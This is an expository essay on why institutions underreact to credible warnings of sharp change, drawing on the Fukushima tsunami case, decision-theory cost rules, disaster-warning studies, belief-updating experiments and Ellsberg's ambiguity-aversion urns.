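# Why institutions underreact to credible warnings of sharp technological change

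## What counts as a credible warning and as an underreaction

Governments, companies and international bodies often receive forecasts of serious harm or sudden change and do little until the change arrives. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and scholars of intelligence work have tried to explain why. Many of their explanations are the same whether the forecast concerns a new technology, such as the atomic bomb or the internet, or a war, epidemic, financial crash or natural disaster. Many warnings turn out to be mistaken, so acting on every one would waste a great deal of money, and doing nothing is sometimes the right choice.

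The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, is a well-documented example. From 2002 the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), assumed a worst-case tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary estimated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could strike. According to The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the executive Sakae Muto responded by asking the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to look into the estimate, and ordered no protective work. In February 2009 TEPCO's chairman and president heard at a meeting that a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) recounts that TEPCO gave its results to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded much of the site to 14 or 15 metres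 above sea level, the plant lost its power supply, and three reactors melted down.

The executives had the figure. TEPCO later said that it had not found the simulations convincing and had wanted more study.

### Terms

An institution is an organisation with lasting roles, rules and budgets, such as a ministry, a regulator, a company or a United Nations agency. Most of its roles and rules remain when staff leave.

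A credible warning is a forecast of serious change or harm that a well-informed person at the time had good reason to take seriously, whether or not it came true. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on this point, that people may be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ...". A lucky guess is not a credible warning, even if the disaster it predicted happens.

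A sharp break, or discontinuity, is a change much faster or larger than the past trend suggests. Such breaks are hard to forecast because nobody has had the chance to test a theory of them. Planners who rely on recent experience also fail to prepare for them. TEPCO, for example, originally designed its Fukushima plant for a 3.1-metre wave, the height of a tsunami that reached that coast from Chile in 1960.

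*Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) defines underreaction in public policy as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Including opportunity is sensible, since a company can harm itself as much by missing a new market as by missing a threat. A response is insufficient if it falls short of what the probability, the stakes and the cost of acting justified, given what people knew at the time.

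### When a warning justifies action

Basic decision theory offers one. An institution should act when

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of that loss that the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 2% and the loss at $10 trillion, and a $20 billion programme would prevent a fifth of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $40 billion, which is twice the cost. The break-even probability is the programme's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the catastrophe happened. Here that is $20 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 1%. The programme is worth funding if the probability is higher than that.

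So the government should pay, even though the catastrophe will probably never come. If it faced fifty separate threats of this size and paid for a programme against each, on average forty-nine of the programmes would look like waste afterwards. Together they would cost $1 trillion, and the one that turned out to be needed would save $2 trillion. A minister who says "this probably won't happen" may be correct, but that is not a reason to refuse.

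The answer changes quickly with the inputs. If the programme would prevent only 5% of the loss, the expected benefit falls to $10 billion and the government should not fund it. The same is true if the probability of the loss is 0.5%, and funding the programme would then be an overreaction. Doubts about whether an action would work therefore matter as much as doubts about whether the harm will occur.

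A rough calculation for Fukushima applies the rule to a real company. Acton and Hibbs report that Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment from massive tsunamis in the wider region, about one every thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. Shareholders who sued the executives put the cost of compensation, decommissioning and decontamination at more than 23 trillion yen, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If watertight rooms had a 50% chance of preventing the disaster (a guess, for illustration), they were worth up to 115 billion yen per decade of protection. That figure is probably too high, because nobody in 2008 knew the eventual bill. The risk at the plant itself may also have looked smaller. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) mentions a survey that found no sediment in the south of Fukushima Prefecture from the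 most recent of these tsunamis, in 869. Even a much lower figure would justify cheap measures, though, and TEPCO had already made some rooms at the plant watertight.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up after the accident, used a different standard. It held that sound managers act against any risk with an "undeniable probability", even before scientists have confirmed the details. The commission is right that managers shouldn't wait for confirmation, and the rule doesn't require them to. But almost every risk has some undeniable probability, and the commission's standard leaves out the cost of acting.

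The rule has limits. Someone has to supply a value for p, and experts may disagree about it or refuse to give one. The rule counts every dollar of loss equally, which suits a government with many risks better than a company that a single loss would ruin. C has to include any harm the action does. The rule also compares acting now only with never acting, though waiting for better information may be better than either.

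*Warning Without Response* (Monnier, Benett and colleagues) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated a return of $26 to $75 on each dollar spent preventing armed conflict in countries that had not yet had a conflict. In the rule's terms, p × e × L is at least 26 times C. If that is even roughly right, governments spend far too little on prevention, though an average across countries is a poor guide to whether any one warning deserves money.

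### Judging past warnings fairly

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how much anyone could have known beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

Japanese judges have disagreed about Fukushima for a similar reason. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that a government earthquake assessment from 2002 had "considerable scientific reliability", reached a similar view of the 2008 wave estimate, and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of them on criminal charges. It found the 2002 assessment less reliable and a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, as Newsday (2025) reported. The Tokyo High Court overturned the damages award that June. These rulings don't quite settle whether TEPCO underreacted. A criminal court decides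 whether a person could have foreseen the event and is to blame for the deaths. Under the cost rule, the only question is whether a small probability justified a moderate expense, and it could have done so even if the executives committed no crime.

Even Acton and Hibbs, who think TEPCO could have prevented the accident, concede that red flags are much easier to spot afterwards and that it is difficult to pick the important geophysical studies out of a steady stream of them. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, finds that many early warnings of the Rwandan genocide were vague or lacked credibility, and some did not meet the basic criteria for a warning at all, although writers on the genocide have often called them plentiful and good. The best protection against hindsight bias is to work from dated documents, establish who had read them, and collect the reassuring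 evidence from the same months, such as TEPCO's sediment survey, along with the alarming evidence.

Studying only disasters can lead to a different mistake. Suppose experts issue a hundred warnings, each with a 2% chance of coming true, and about two do. A historian who starts with those two disasters will find a warning before each, and may conclude that people who give warnings are usually right and that institutions ignore them. This leaves out the other ninety-eight warnings. Some of those were false alarms, meaning that no harm followed and protective action wasn't the reason. Others may have worked, but as Ikani notes, a successful warning can look just like a false alarm because it gave someone time to prevent the harm. Ikani also finds that research on intelligence focuses on single failures, partly because successes are less visible and often stay classified.

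An essay in The Cipher Brief by a former US intelligence officer lists the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Russian seizure of Crimea, Covid-19, the fall of Kabul and the Hamas attack of October 2023, and concludes that analysts are rarely the bottleneck. That may be true, but a list of disasters can't support it, because such a list necessarily excludes false alarms. Meyer points out that nobody knows whether underreaction or overreaction is more common. Reforms based only on missed warnings, such as issuing more alerts and acting earlier, could lead to expensive overreactions, and then to paralysis once there are more warnings than anyone can act on.

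### From forecast to action

Before a forecast changes what an institution does, decision-makers have to believe it and judge it usable even though nobody knows the odds. Someone has to take it to a person with the authority to act, and that person's peers, who may be other experts, rival firms or allied governments, have to support it. Staff then have to change how they work, and someone has to pay for the change.

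The order of the steps varies, and failure at any one of them can be enough to stop the process. If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, only about 26% of warnings would lead to action. This figure is only an illustration, because in practice the steps affect one another (people believe what their peers believe). But it shows that an institution can fail to act on most warnings without being especially bad at any one step.

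The tsunami estimate reached TEPCO's top management within about a year, so the underreaction was not due to the warning failing to reach them. The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO postponed protective measures on the grounds that probabilistic methods for tsunamis were technically uncertain. It also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules because they would interfere with running the plants and weaken its position in possible lawsuits.

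It is often hard to tell which step failed. In 2015 the consultant Roger Dennis and a team warned New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could cut their supply chains. Two large companies had commissioned the study, and the team interviewed senior officials for it. According to Day and Dennis, neither the government nor the private sector made noticeable changes. They partly blame the report itself, which was dense and came with no press release or meeting of influential people. They also observe that the country's leaders had never lived through a pandemic. Either or both of these factors could explain the inaction.

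Ikani has proposed a shorter version of the sequence for judging intelligence warnings. It grades the quality of the analysis, the communication of the warning inside the organisation, and the willingness of decision-makers to listen, each on a scale from full success to complete failure. Grading these separately is better than calling the whole case a failure because harm occurred, since reforming the analysts will not help if they saw the threat and reported it clearly.

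The scale ends at the point where leaders accept a warning and consider what to do. This affects how the warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine are judged. Ikani counts the American warning as a success, because US agencies described the attack in detail and the Biden administration believed them. The Cipher Brief essay treats the same events as a failure to act, since governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and greatly increased lethal aid only after the invasion had begun. Both descriptions are accurate, because Ikani assesses whether leaders believed the warning and the essay assesses whether governments acted on it. Peers mattered here as well. The French and German governments stayed unconvinced, partly because they remembered the faulty American intelligence on Iraq two decades earlier.

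### How political scientists classify over- and underreaction

Meyer treats underreaction and overreaction as two forms of the same failure to use available knowledge and means in time and in proportion to the threat. He divides the possible errors into mistakes about the threat and mistakes about the response, and classifies six cases accordingly.

| Kind of error | Underreaction | Overreaction |
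|---|---|---|
| Probability of the threat | Too low: 11 September attacks, Ukraine 2014 | Too high: Icelandic ash cloud 2010 |
| Severity of the threat | Too low: financial crisis 2008, 11 September attacks | Too high: swine flu 2009 |
| Scope of the response | Too narrow: financial crisis 2008 | Too broad: Iraq 2003, ash cloud 2010 |
| Scale of the response | Too small: Ukraine 2014 | Too large: Iraq 2003, swine flu 2009 |

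The categories fit the cost rule fairly well. Probability is p, severity is L, and a badly designed response has too low an e or too high a C. Meyer adds timing, since a response can come too late or too early. Six months before an attack, a government has very little evidence. By the time the evidence is strong, a few hours before the attack, most of the government's options have gone, so e shrinks as confidence in p grows.

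One of the three causes Meyer proposes for both kinds of error is learning the wrong lesson from a recent, vivid event. Before the swine flu outbreak, epidemiologists had been preparing for bird flu, a far deadlier virus. The World Health Organization judged the spread of swine flu correctly but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Past success can also mislead. British policy-makers concluded from Kosovo that force could change a regime and that public opinion would come round afterwards, and they applied this lesson to Iraq.

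Another cause is silos, units that each handle one kind of risk and have little contact with one another. When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe in 2010, aviation authorities followed guidance to avoid ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days, and the closure cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities were responsible for preventing crashes, not for stranded passengers. Silos can also leave gaps. Before September 2001, neither the FBI nor the CIA fully covered the threat that foreign terrorists posed inside the United States.

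The remaining cause is a strong prior preference for acting or for not acting. For example, planners of the Iraq war assumed the worst about leaving Saddam Hussein in place and the best about what would follow his removal. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that some of these errors are intentional. Politicians who feel vulnerable to voters may overreact to please them, or underreact to avoid blame. Better forecasts would do little to change how these politicians behave.

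All three causes fit Fukushima. The first design wave was based on the 1960 tsunami, nuclear officials were unwilling to take advice from experts outside their field, and TEPCO had commercial and legal reasons to prefer delay. But this fit may be weak evidence, because Meyer chose cases that the press had already covered as possible fiascos, and none in which an institution responded about right. Organisations that respond well may also have silos, vivid memories and strong preferences, and we cannot tell from six failures whether they have fewer of them. Meyer therefore offers the three causes as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

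## Normalcy bias and the slow revision of belief

Before an institution can act on a warning, people inside it have to believe it. Sociologists have studied this step most closely in disasters, where they can ask residents what they heard and when they left. Disbelief is the usual first response, according to *Warning* (Drabek, 1986), a chapter in an inventory of findings from the field. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) draws the same conclusion from about three decades of field studies, most of them American. People who hear a distant explosion take it for a truck backfiring, and people whose house trembles blame heavy traffic. They interpret vague warnings in the most hopeful way.

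Quarantelli called this normalcy bias. Psychologists later broadened the term to cover any tendency to underestimate how likely a disruption is or how far it will go. They also described an opposite error, abnormalcy bias, or underestimating how well people will cope. Officials who hold back a warning for fear of panic make that error, since Quarantelli found that panic is very rare in disasters.

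### How people respond to disaster warnings

One of the most detailed studies concerns a flood in Denver, Colorado, on a river that had not had a major flood for a hundred years. Police drove through the suburbs announcing that a 20-foot wall of water was coming and that residents had 5 to 15 minutes to leave. Drabek and a colleague studied a random sample of 278 of the roughly 3,700 families that had evacuated. Thompson (1986), in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*, gives their figures for how families responded to different messages.

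| Message | Carried on as before | Tried to confirm it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some areas are flooding or evacuating | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| The river is rising | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Flood water is coming down the river | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Evacuate | 22% | 18% | 60% |

The source of the message mattered too. About 60% of people who heard the advice from the media or from friends and relatives were sceptical, compared with 22% of those who heard it from the authorities. One woman asked the police in a car that was broadcasting the order which theatre they were advertising. The effect of the source is hard to separate from the effect of the wording, because the police were probably more likely than a radio station to say "evacuate". The flood did a lot of damage but killed nobody, because the families had left in time, many of them after doubting the warning and checking it.

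After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture, Japan, in 2014, the prefecture ran a disaster education campaign. *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021) reports that the share of residents who had checked shelters and escape routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. Yet only 0.74% of residents evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018.

Disbelief is only one possible explanation for that number. Ohtake accepts that staying at home may have been rational for some people, since leaving always involves travel, discomfort and lost privacy, while the flood may never reach a particular house. Other residents may have meant to go and kept putting it off, or looked outside and seen that their neighbours were staying. By the cost rule, 0.74% could be far too low or roughly right, depending on how many residents lived in dangerous places, which the figure doesn't show.

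People can also delay for reasons other than doubt. *How to Get Out Alive* (Ripley, 2005) describes a US government study of nearly 900 people who escaped from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. They waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and about 1,000 people in the towers took the time to shut down their computers. Scientific American's *9/11 survivors describe escapes in bid for safer skyscraper construction* reported that British researchers interviewed 271 survivors, more than half of whom said they had delayed to find out what was happening. Those people took between 1.5 and 2.6 times as long as others to start leaving. *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster* (Mawson, 2005) argues that people under threat typically look for familiar people and places before they think of fleeing. This fits Denver, where 41% of the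 families were apart when the first warnings came and immediately wanted to find one another.

### Is the bias as common as people say?

Popular articles often claim that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* gives 70% but names no study. Writers who give 80% have cited the same article.

The number probably comes from Ripley's piece in *Time*, which io9 lists among its sources. Ripley wrote that 10% to 15% of people stay calm and act quickly, that another 15% or less become hysterical, and that the vast majority "do very little". The famous figure seems to come from subtracting the two small groups from 100%, which leaves at least 70%. It describes people in the middle of a disaster, such as passengers sitting still in a burning aircraft, not people who have been warned of one. Ripley's article also reports that at least 70% of World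 Trade Center survivors spoke to someone else before trying to leave, but talking to a colleague is not the same as disbelief.

Specialists dispute the idea that most people are passive in the face of danger. Quarantelli found such passivity "very rare" and found that people become more active the nearer they think the threat is. Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on warnings for nuclear power plant emergencies and concluded that people do protect themselves, depending on what the warning contains and how it reaches them. Nobody has a reliable figure for the percentage of people who show normalcy bias, and a single percentage may not make sense, since the Denver figures changed so much with the wording.

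In *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, Yamori (2009) argues that the bias develops after the event, when people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they are facing an alert. A resident might hear an alert, watch the river and phone a neighbour. If the flood comes, an interviewer asks why she stayed, and she answers that she thought it would be all right. Nobody would ask if the river had stayed within its banks, and the same behaviour would look sensible.

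This is a serious objection to evidence from interviews, including the Denver study. It has less force against evidence about what people did, because a family can remember whether it left more accurately than what it believed at six o'clock. People do wait and look for confirmation, and they leave sooner if the warning is specific and comes from someone in authority. But this doesn't show that they misjudged the danger, because a researcher would need to know how much the evidence should have changed their beliefs, and nobody knows this for a real flood.

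### Measuring underreaction with cards

In a laboratory the researcher can choose the evidence and calculate the right answer. A common way to measure the error is the formula

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × prior odds

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are those a person holds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those held afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the harm is coming than if it isn't. When c is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief. A person underreacts when c is below 1, which psychologists call conservatism, and overreacts when c is above 1.

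Suppose a minister thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious epidemic this year. A laboratory then sends a result that is 50 times more probable if an epidemic is coming than if it is not. The odds should rise to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. If the minister's c is 0.5, he treats the result as only about 7 times more probable, the square root of 50, and his estimate rises to only about 7%.

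A minister who raises his estimate from 1% to 7% may feel that he has taken the report very seriously. But if a protective programme is worth its cost at any probability above 10%, he will reject it when he should fund it. He would need a second, independent result of the same strength to reach 34%, and by then the correct figure would be 96%.

Most experiments have found that people underreact to evidence. However, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that researchers had almost always tested fairly strong evidence. A large survey of the field lists more than 500 experimental conditions of the simplest type, and in all of them the signal pointed the right way at least 60% of the time.

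They therefore tested 500 people online with 16 strengths of evidence, some of them very weak. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. Each person saw one card from the chosen deck and gave the percentage chance that the deck was green. For example, if 70% of the green deck and 30% of the purple deck were diamonds, seeing a diamond should make someone 70% sure that the deck was green.

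When the right answer was above about 67%, people's estimates stayed too close to 50%. When it was between 50% and 60%, their estimates moved too far from 50%, and they treated the weakest cards as twice as informative as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%.

The results fit a curve in which people, on average, treated evidence of strength S (the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio) as though its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. By this curve, a card that should make someone 95% sure makes them about 88% sure. If the curve held for the minister's laboratory result, c would be about 0.64 and the minister would reach 11%. This is an extrapolation, because the strongest cards had a likelihood ratio of only about 20 and everyone in the experiment started from 50%.

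Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can't tell exactly how strong a piece of evidence is, so they shift their impression of it towards the strength they are used to. Weak evidence then seems stronger than it is, and strong evidence seems weaker. In support of this, people who scored better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, as did people with more practice at the task. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many uninformative ones and too few informative ones.

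People playing card games for small prizes may behave differently from professionals with money at stake, so the researchers also studied betting and financial markets. If prices reflect rational beliefs, the amount they move should on average match the amount of uncertainty that news removes. In over 5 million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, and in over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and news was weak. Close to the end, when news was strong, they tended to move too little. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they are less clean evidence than the card games, but they show the same pattern.

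An institution that behaved like this would seem both jumpy and slow, because it would hold meetings about every minor headline but treat a decisive result as only somewhat more important.

### Noticing that the rules have changed

With the cards, the deck stayed the same throughout a question, but a warning of sharp change is usually a claim that the process itself has switched, so the old pattern no longer holds. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people notice such a switch. In three experiments, two on estimating probabilities and one on making predictions, they tested what they call system neglect, in which people react mainly to the signal in front of them and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. The relevant features of the system are how often it changes and how reliable its signals are.

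People can err in both directions if they neglect how likely a change is and how strongly the evidence points to one. In a hypothetical example, a machine starts out producing mostly red balls and may switch to producing mostly blue ones. There is a 20% chance that it has switched before the first ball, and a blue ball is nine times more probable after a switch. If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch is 69%. With a second machine, the chance of a switch is 2% and a blue ball is only one and a half times more probable after one, so a blue first ball raises the probability of a switch to only 3%. Someone who looks mostly at the ball might say 30% in both cases, which is far too low for the first machine and far too high for the second.

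Massey and Wu found that underreaction was most common in unstable environments with precise signals, and overreaction in stable environments with noisy signals. This finding partly overlaps with the card results, since precise signals are strong ones, but the instability of the environment is an additional cause.

A period of rapid technological change with clear test results is an unstable environment with precise signals, so people can be expected to tend to underreact to it. The finding also explains why the same managers may have spent the previous decade overreacting to noise. Unlike laboratory subjects, real managers are not told how often the system changes. Managers at a company with thirty quiet years behind it may honestly estimate that such changes are very rare. Their slow response could then be a correct update from a prior that was too low.

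### Distrust of a surprising source

All of these calculations assume that people accept what they are told about the evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, drop that assumption. In their theory, a person follows Bayes' rule but isn't sure that the source has described its evidence correctly. The person gives a weight τ (tau) to the source's account of how often it sends each message, and 1 − τ to some alternative account.

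Their example is an email from a colleague asking for money. The request is so unlikely to come from the colleague that the reader starts to suspect a scam. The message has changed the reader's opinion of both the facts and its source.

The effect can be large even when trust starts high. Suppose a research institute says it has a 50% chance of issuing a red alert if a break is coming and a 1% chance if one isn't. The likelihood ratio is 50, so an official who fully trusts the institute should raise their probability of a break from 1% to 34%, as before. But suppose the official is only 90% sure of this account and sees a 10% chance that the institute is alarmist and issues alerts 20% of the time whatever is happening. The probability of an alert is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%, if a break is coming, and 2.9% if one isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to about 16, and the official's probability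 of a break rises to only 14%.

If the institute makes its alerts rarer, the doubtful official believes them even less. Suppose the probabilities are 5% and 0.1%, which keeps the ratio at 50. An official who fully trusts the institute still reaches 34%. The doubtful official now reaches only 3%, because an alarmist institute explains such a rare message much better, and the official's trust in the institute falls from 90% to about 6%. An institute that saves its strongest alert for extreme cases may therefore get the weakest response to it, unless it has already earned a lot of trust.

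Some experiments support the theory. Noor and Yang cite one in which making a signal rarer changed people's beliefs even though the likelihood ratio stayed the same, and another in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not fully confident in the description of the evidence. But the theory is flexible, since someone who underreacts for any reason might look distrustful, and a researcher usually has to infer the alternative account from the person's behaviour.

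Distrust can also be justified. For *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, Ahmadi, Karampourian and Samarghandi (2022) interviewed residents and managers in Poldokhtar, an Iranian city that flooded in 2019. People there said they had become distrustful because they had prepared for big floods several times after warnings and no flood had come. If a source has a poor record, revising one's beliefs only slightly in response to its warnings is correct and is not underreaction.

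Distrust may also explain TEPCO's response to the 2008 wave estimate, which was nearly three times the company's own assumption. Such an alarming estimate made it easier to suspect the model. But a company that simply didn't want to build a wall would also have called the simulations unconvincing. One sign of honest distrust is quickly paying for an independent check that could settle the matter.

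### Policymakers and climate forecasts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested policymakers in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. They interviewed 217 participants from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Over half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations.

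Each person first assigned probabilities to four ranges of warming by 2100, given the pledges that countries had made: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. The interviewer then described a future in which emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and showed the person a chart of 30 climate models' predictions for it. Finally, the person gave new probabilities, assuming emissions followed that path.

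About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. On average, people's new answers were still closer to their first estimates than to the forecast. Bosetti and colleagues consider this a mistake for anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models.

European MBA students who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation also answered the main questions. (The paper gives the number of students as 140 in one place and 113 in another.) The students started with similar beliefs but revised them more, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly. So the people whose job was to use the forecasts gave them less weight than students playing the same role.

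Bosetti and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale against 4 for the students. Negotiators, who ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers, may have been reluctant to give an answer that conflicted with their country's position. And some people may have let their doubts about the emissions path affect their estimates, even though the interviewer had told them to take it as given.

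If that last explanation is right, part of the apparent conservatism comes from how people understood the question. Another reason for caution is that only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%. The researchers had to rescale the rest, though their main results held without the rescaling. A sceptical policymaker might also think that the 30 models share some of the same errors, and that the true range is wider than the chart suggests. This could justify spreading the probabilities more widely, but it is a poor reason to leave all four unchanged.

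Some participants in the study saw a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, and others saw the same box with a dot for every model. The policymakers who saw the dots generally moved closer to the forecast. The format made no difference to the students, so testing charts on students may not show which one works best for policymakers.

### Steady growth that looks like a break

A change can surprise people even when it follows its past trend exactly. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it increases by a constant percentage. People tend to project such growth as closer to a straight line.

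A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 16 in four years, adding 8 in the last year. Someone who expects it to keep adding 8 a year will predict 56 after five more years, but it will reach 512, about nine times as much. The error grows with time, so a forecast can look reasonable for a year or two before it fails badly.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that was growing exponentially and asked them to estimate its later values. The typical answer was far too low. During the first months of Covid-19, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans made a similar mistake about the growth in cases, and that correcting it increased support for social distancing. This suggests that the bias can affect what people want governments to do, though stating support for a measure in a survey is easier than accepting what it requires.

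Growth with a constant doubling time is predictable from the past trend, but it can feel like a sharp break to anyone watching the level. A product that starts at 1% of a market and doubles its share every year has only 16% after four years, and most competitors may still regard it as niche. If the doubling continued, it would have 64% two years later, and those competitors would say the market had changed suddenly.

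The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For a true break, an institution needs new evidence and has to give it enough weight. For steady exponential growth, it may already have all the data and could see what is coming by plotting them on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. But extending every exponential curve indefinitely will produce false alarms, because no product can have more than 100% of a market and epidemics run out of people to infect.

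### From individuals to institutions

Institutions differ from individuals, and researchers know much less about how institutions revise their beliefs. TEPCO had almost three years to decide, while a family in Denver had minutes. An institution can also hire a statistician to apply Bayes' rule, and it can decide in advance what evidence would make it act. These advantages ought to reduce the errors described above.

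The evidence that they do so is not encouraging. Markets still seem to underreact to strong news, even though they bring together many people who lose money when they are wrong. The Paris policymakers were experienced and well informed, but they revised their beliefs less than the students did. In Poldokhtar, Ahmadi and colleagues found that officials had also played down the flood and had not evacuated government offices that were at risk. The study covered only 17 managers and 10 residents from one city, but it shows that professional disaster managers don't always believe warnings.

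Averaging a committee's opinions may correct the errors if some members overreact and others underreact, but it doesn't correct an error they all share. If every member has a c of 0.5, the average will be as conservative as each of them. A committee can underreact even when every member has updated correctly. Suppose two officials start at 1% and each receives a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50. Each correctly reports 34%. A chairman who averages the two reports also gets 34%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 96%. To get the right answer, the members have to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

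It's also hard to tell what an institution believes. A negotiator may privately accept a forecast and still repeat the national position, and a company may keep an old estimate in its official documents because changing it would have legal consequences. From outside, both look like a failure to revise beliefs. After Britain's Covid-19 inquiry published its second report in November 2025, commentators applied the term "normalcy bias" to governments, as in Resilience's *Normalcy Bias* (2026). The term may describe how a slow government behaves, but it doesn't explain why, since ministers may have disbelieved the warning or believed it and had other reasons to wait.

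The habit of seeking confirmation probably carries over best from individuals to institutions, where it may do more damage than in a family. According to research that Ripley describes, people told to leave before a hurricane or flood typically check with four or more sources first. Checking worked in Denver because the sources were close at hand and the flood was already coming down the river. An institution that faces a rare threat can also ask for another study, as TEPCO did. But a tsunami that comes about once in a thousand years gives no further signs while experts deliberate, so an institution that insists on certainty may not get it until the disaster happens.

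## Ambiguity aversion: acting when the odds are unknown

An official can believe a warning and still not know what to do, because nobody can say how likely the harm is. One expert may put it at 1%, another at 9%, and a third may refuse to give a number. Economists call this ambiguity, uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or disputed, and distinguish it from risk, in which the probabilities are known, as they are for a fair coin. Physicists' early estimates of the critical mass of an atomic bomb (the least uranium that would explode) ran from about a kilogram to many tonnes, and no statistician could have turned that range into reliable odds.

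Ambiguity aversion means preferring options with known odds to options with unknown odds. Warnings of sharp technological change nearly always come with vague odds, so acting on them and ignoring them are both options with unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse government could therefore underreact or overreact, depending on what exactly it doesn't know.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) gave the classic demonstration of ambiguity aversion. He asked people to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100.

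Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they also prefer the known urn when betting on black. No single probability fits both choices. The first implies that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50%, and the second implies the same for black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

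| The bet wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People usually prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both of those bets, so this preference suggests they think black is more likely. These choices break the sure-thing principle, which holds that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage had made the principle part of his theory of rational choice. Ellsberg reported that many people, including Savage, kept to their answers after being shown the conflict.

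In Ellsberg's account, ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information, so more information doesn't always reduce it. A minister with ten reports that contradict one another may face more ambiguity than a minister with only one report. Ellsberg expected a lot of ambiguity in the results of research and development and in the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

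### Two rules for choosing without a single probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that people in this position consider a set of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. In symbols,

value of an option = the minimum, over every P in C, of E_P[u]

where C is the set of probabilities the person thinks possible, u measures how much the person values each outcome, and E_P[u] is the average value of the option if P is correct. The person then picks the option with the highest minimum.

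Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. If only the money matters, a bet on red from that urn is worth $40 at worst, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50, so the rule predicts that this person will prefer the known urn for both colors, as people usually do.

The rule also explains hedging. Someone who puts half the stake on red and half on black in the unknown urn gets $50 whichever color is drawn. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is that a person who likes two bets equally will like a mixture of them at least as much. An ambiguity-averse person may like the mixture more, because it removes the ambiguity.

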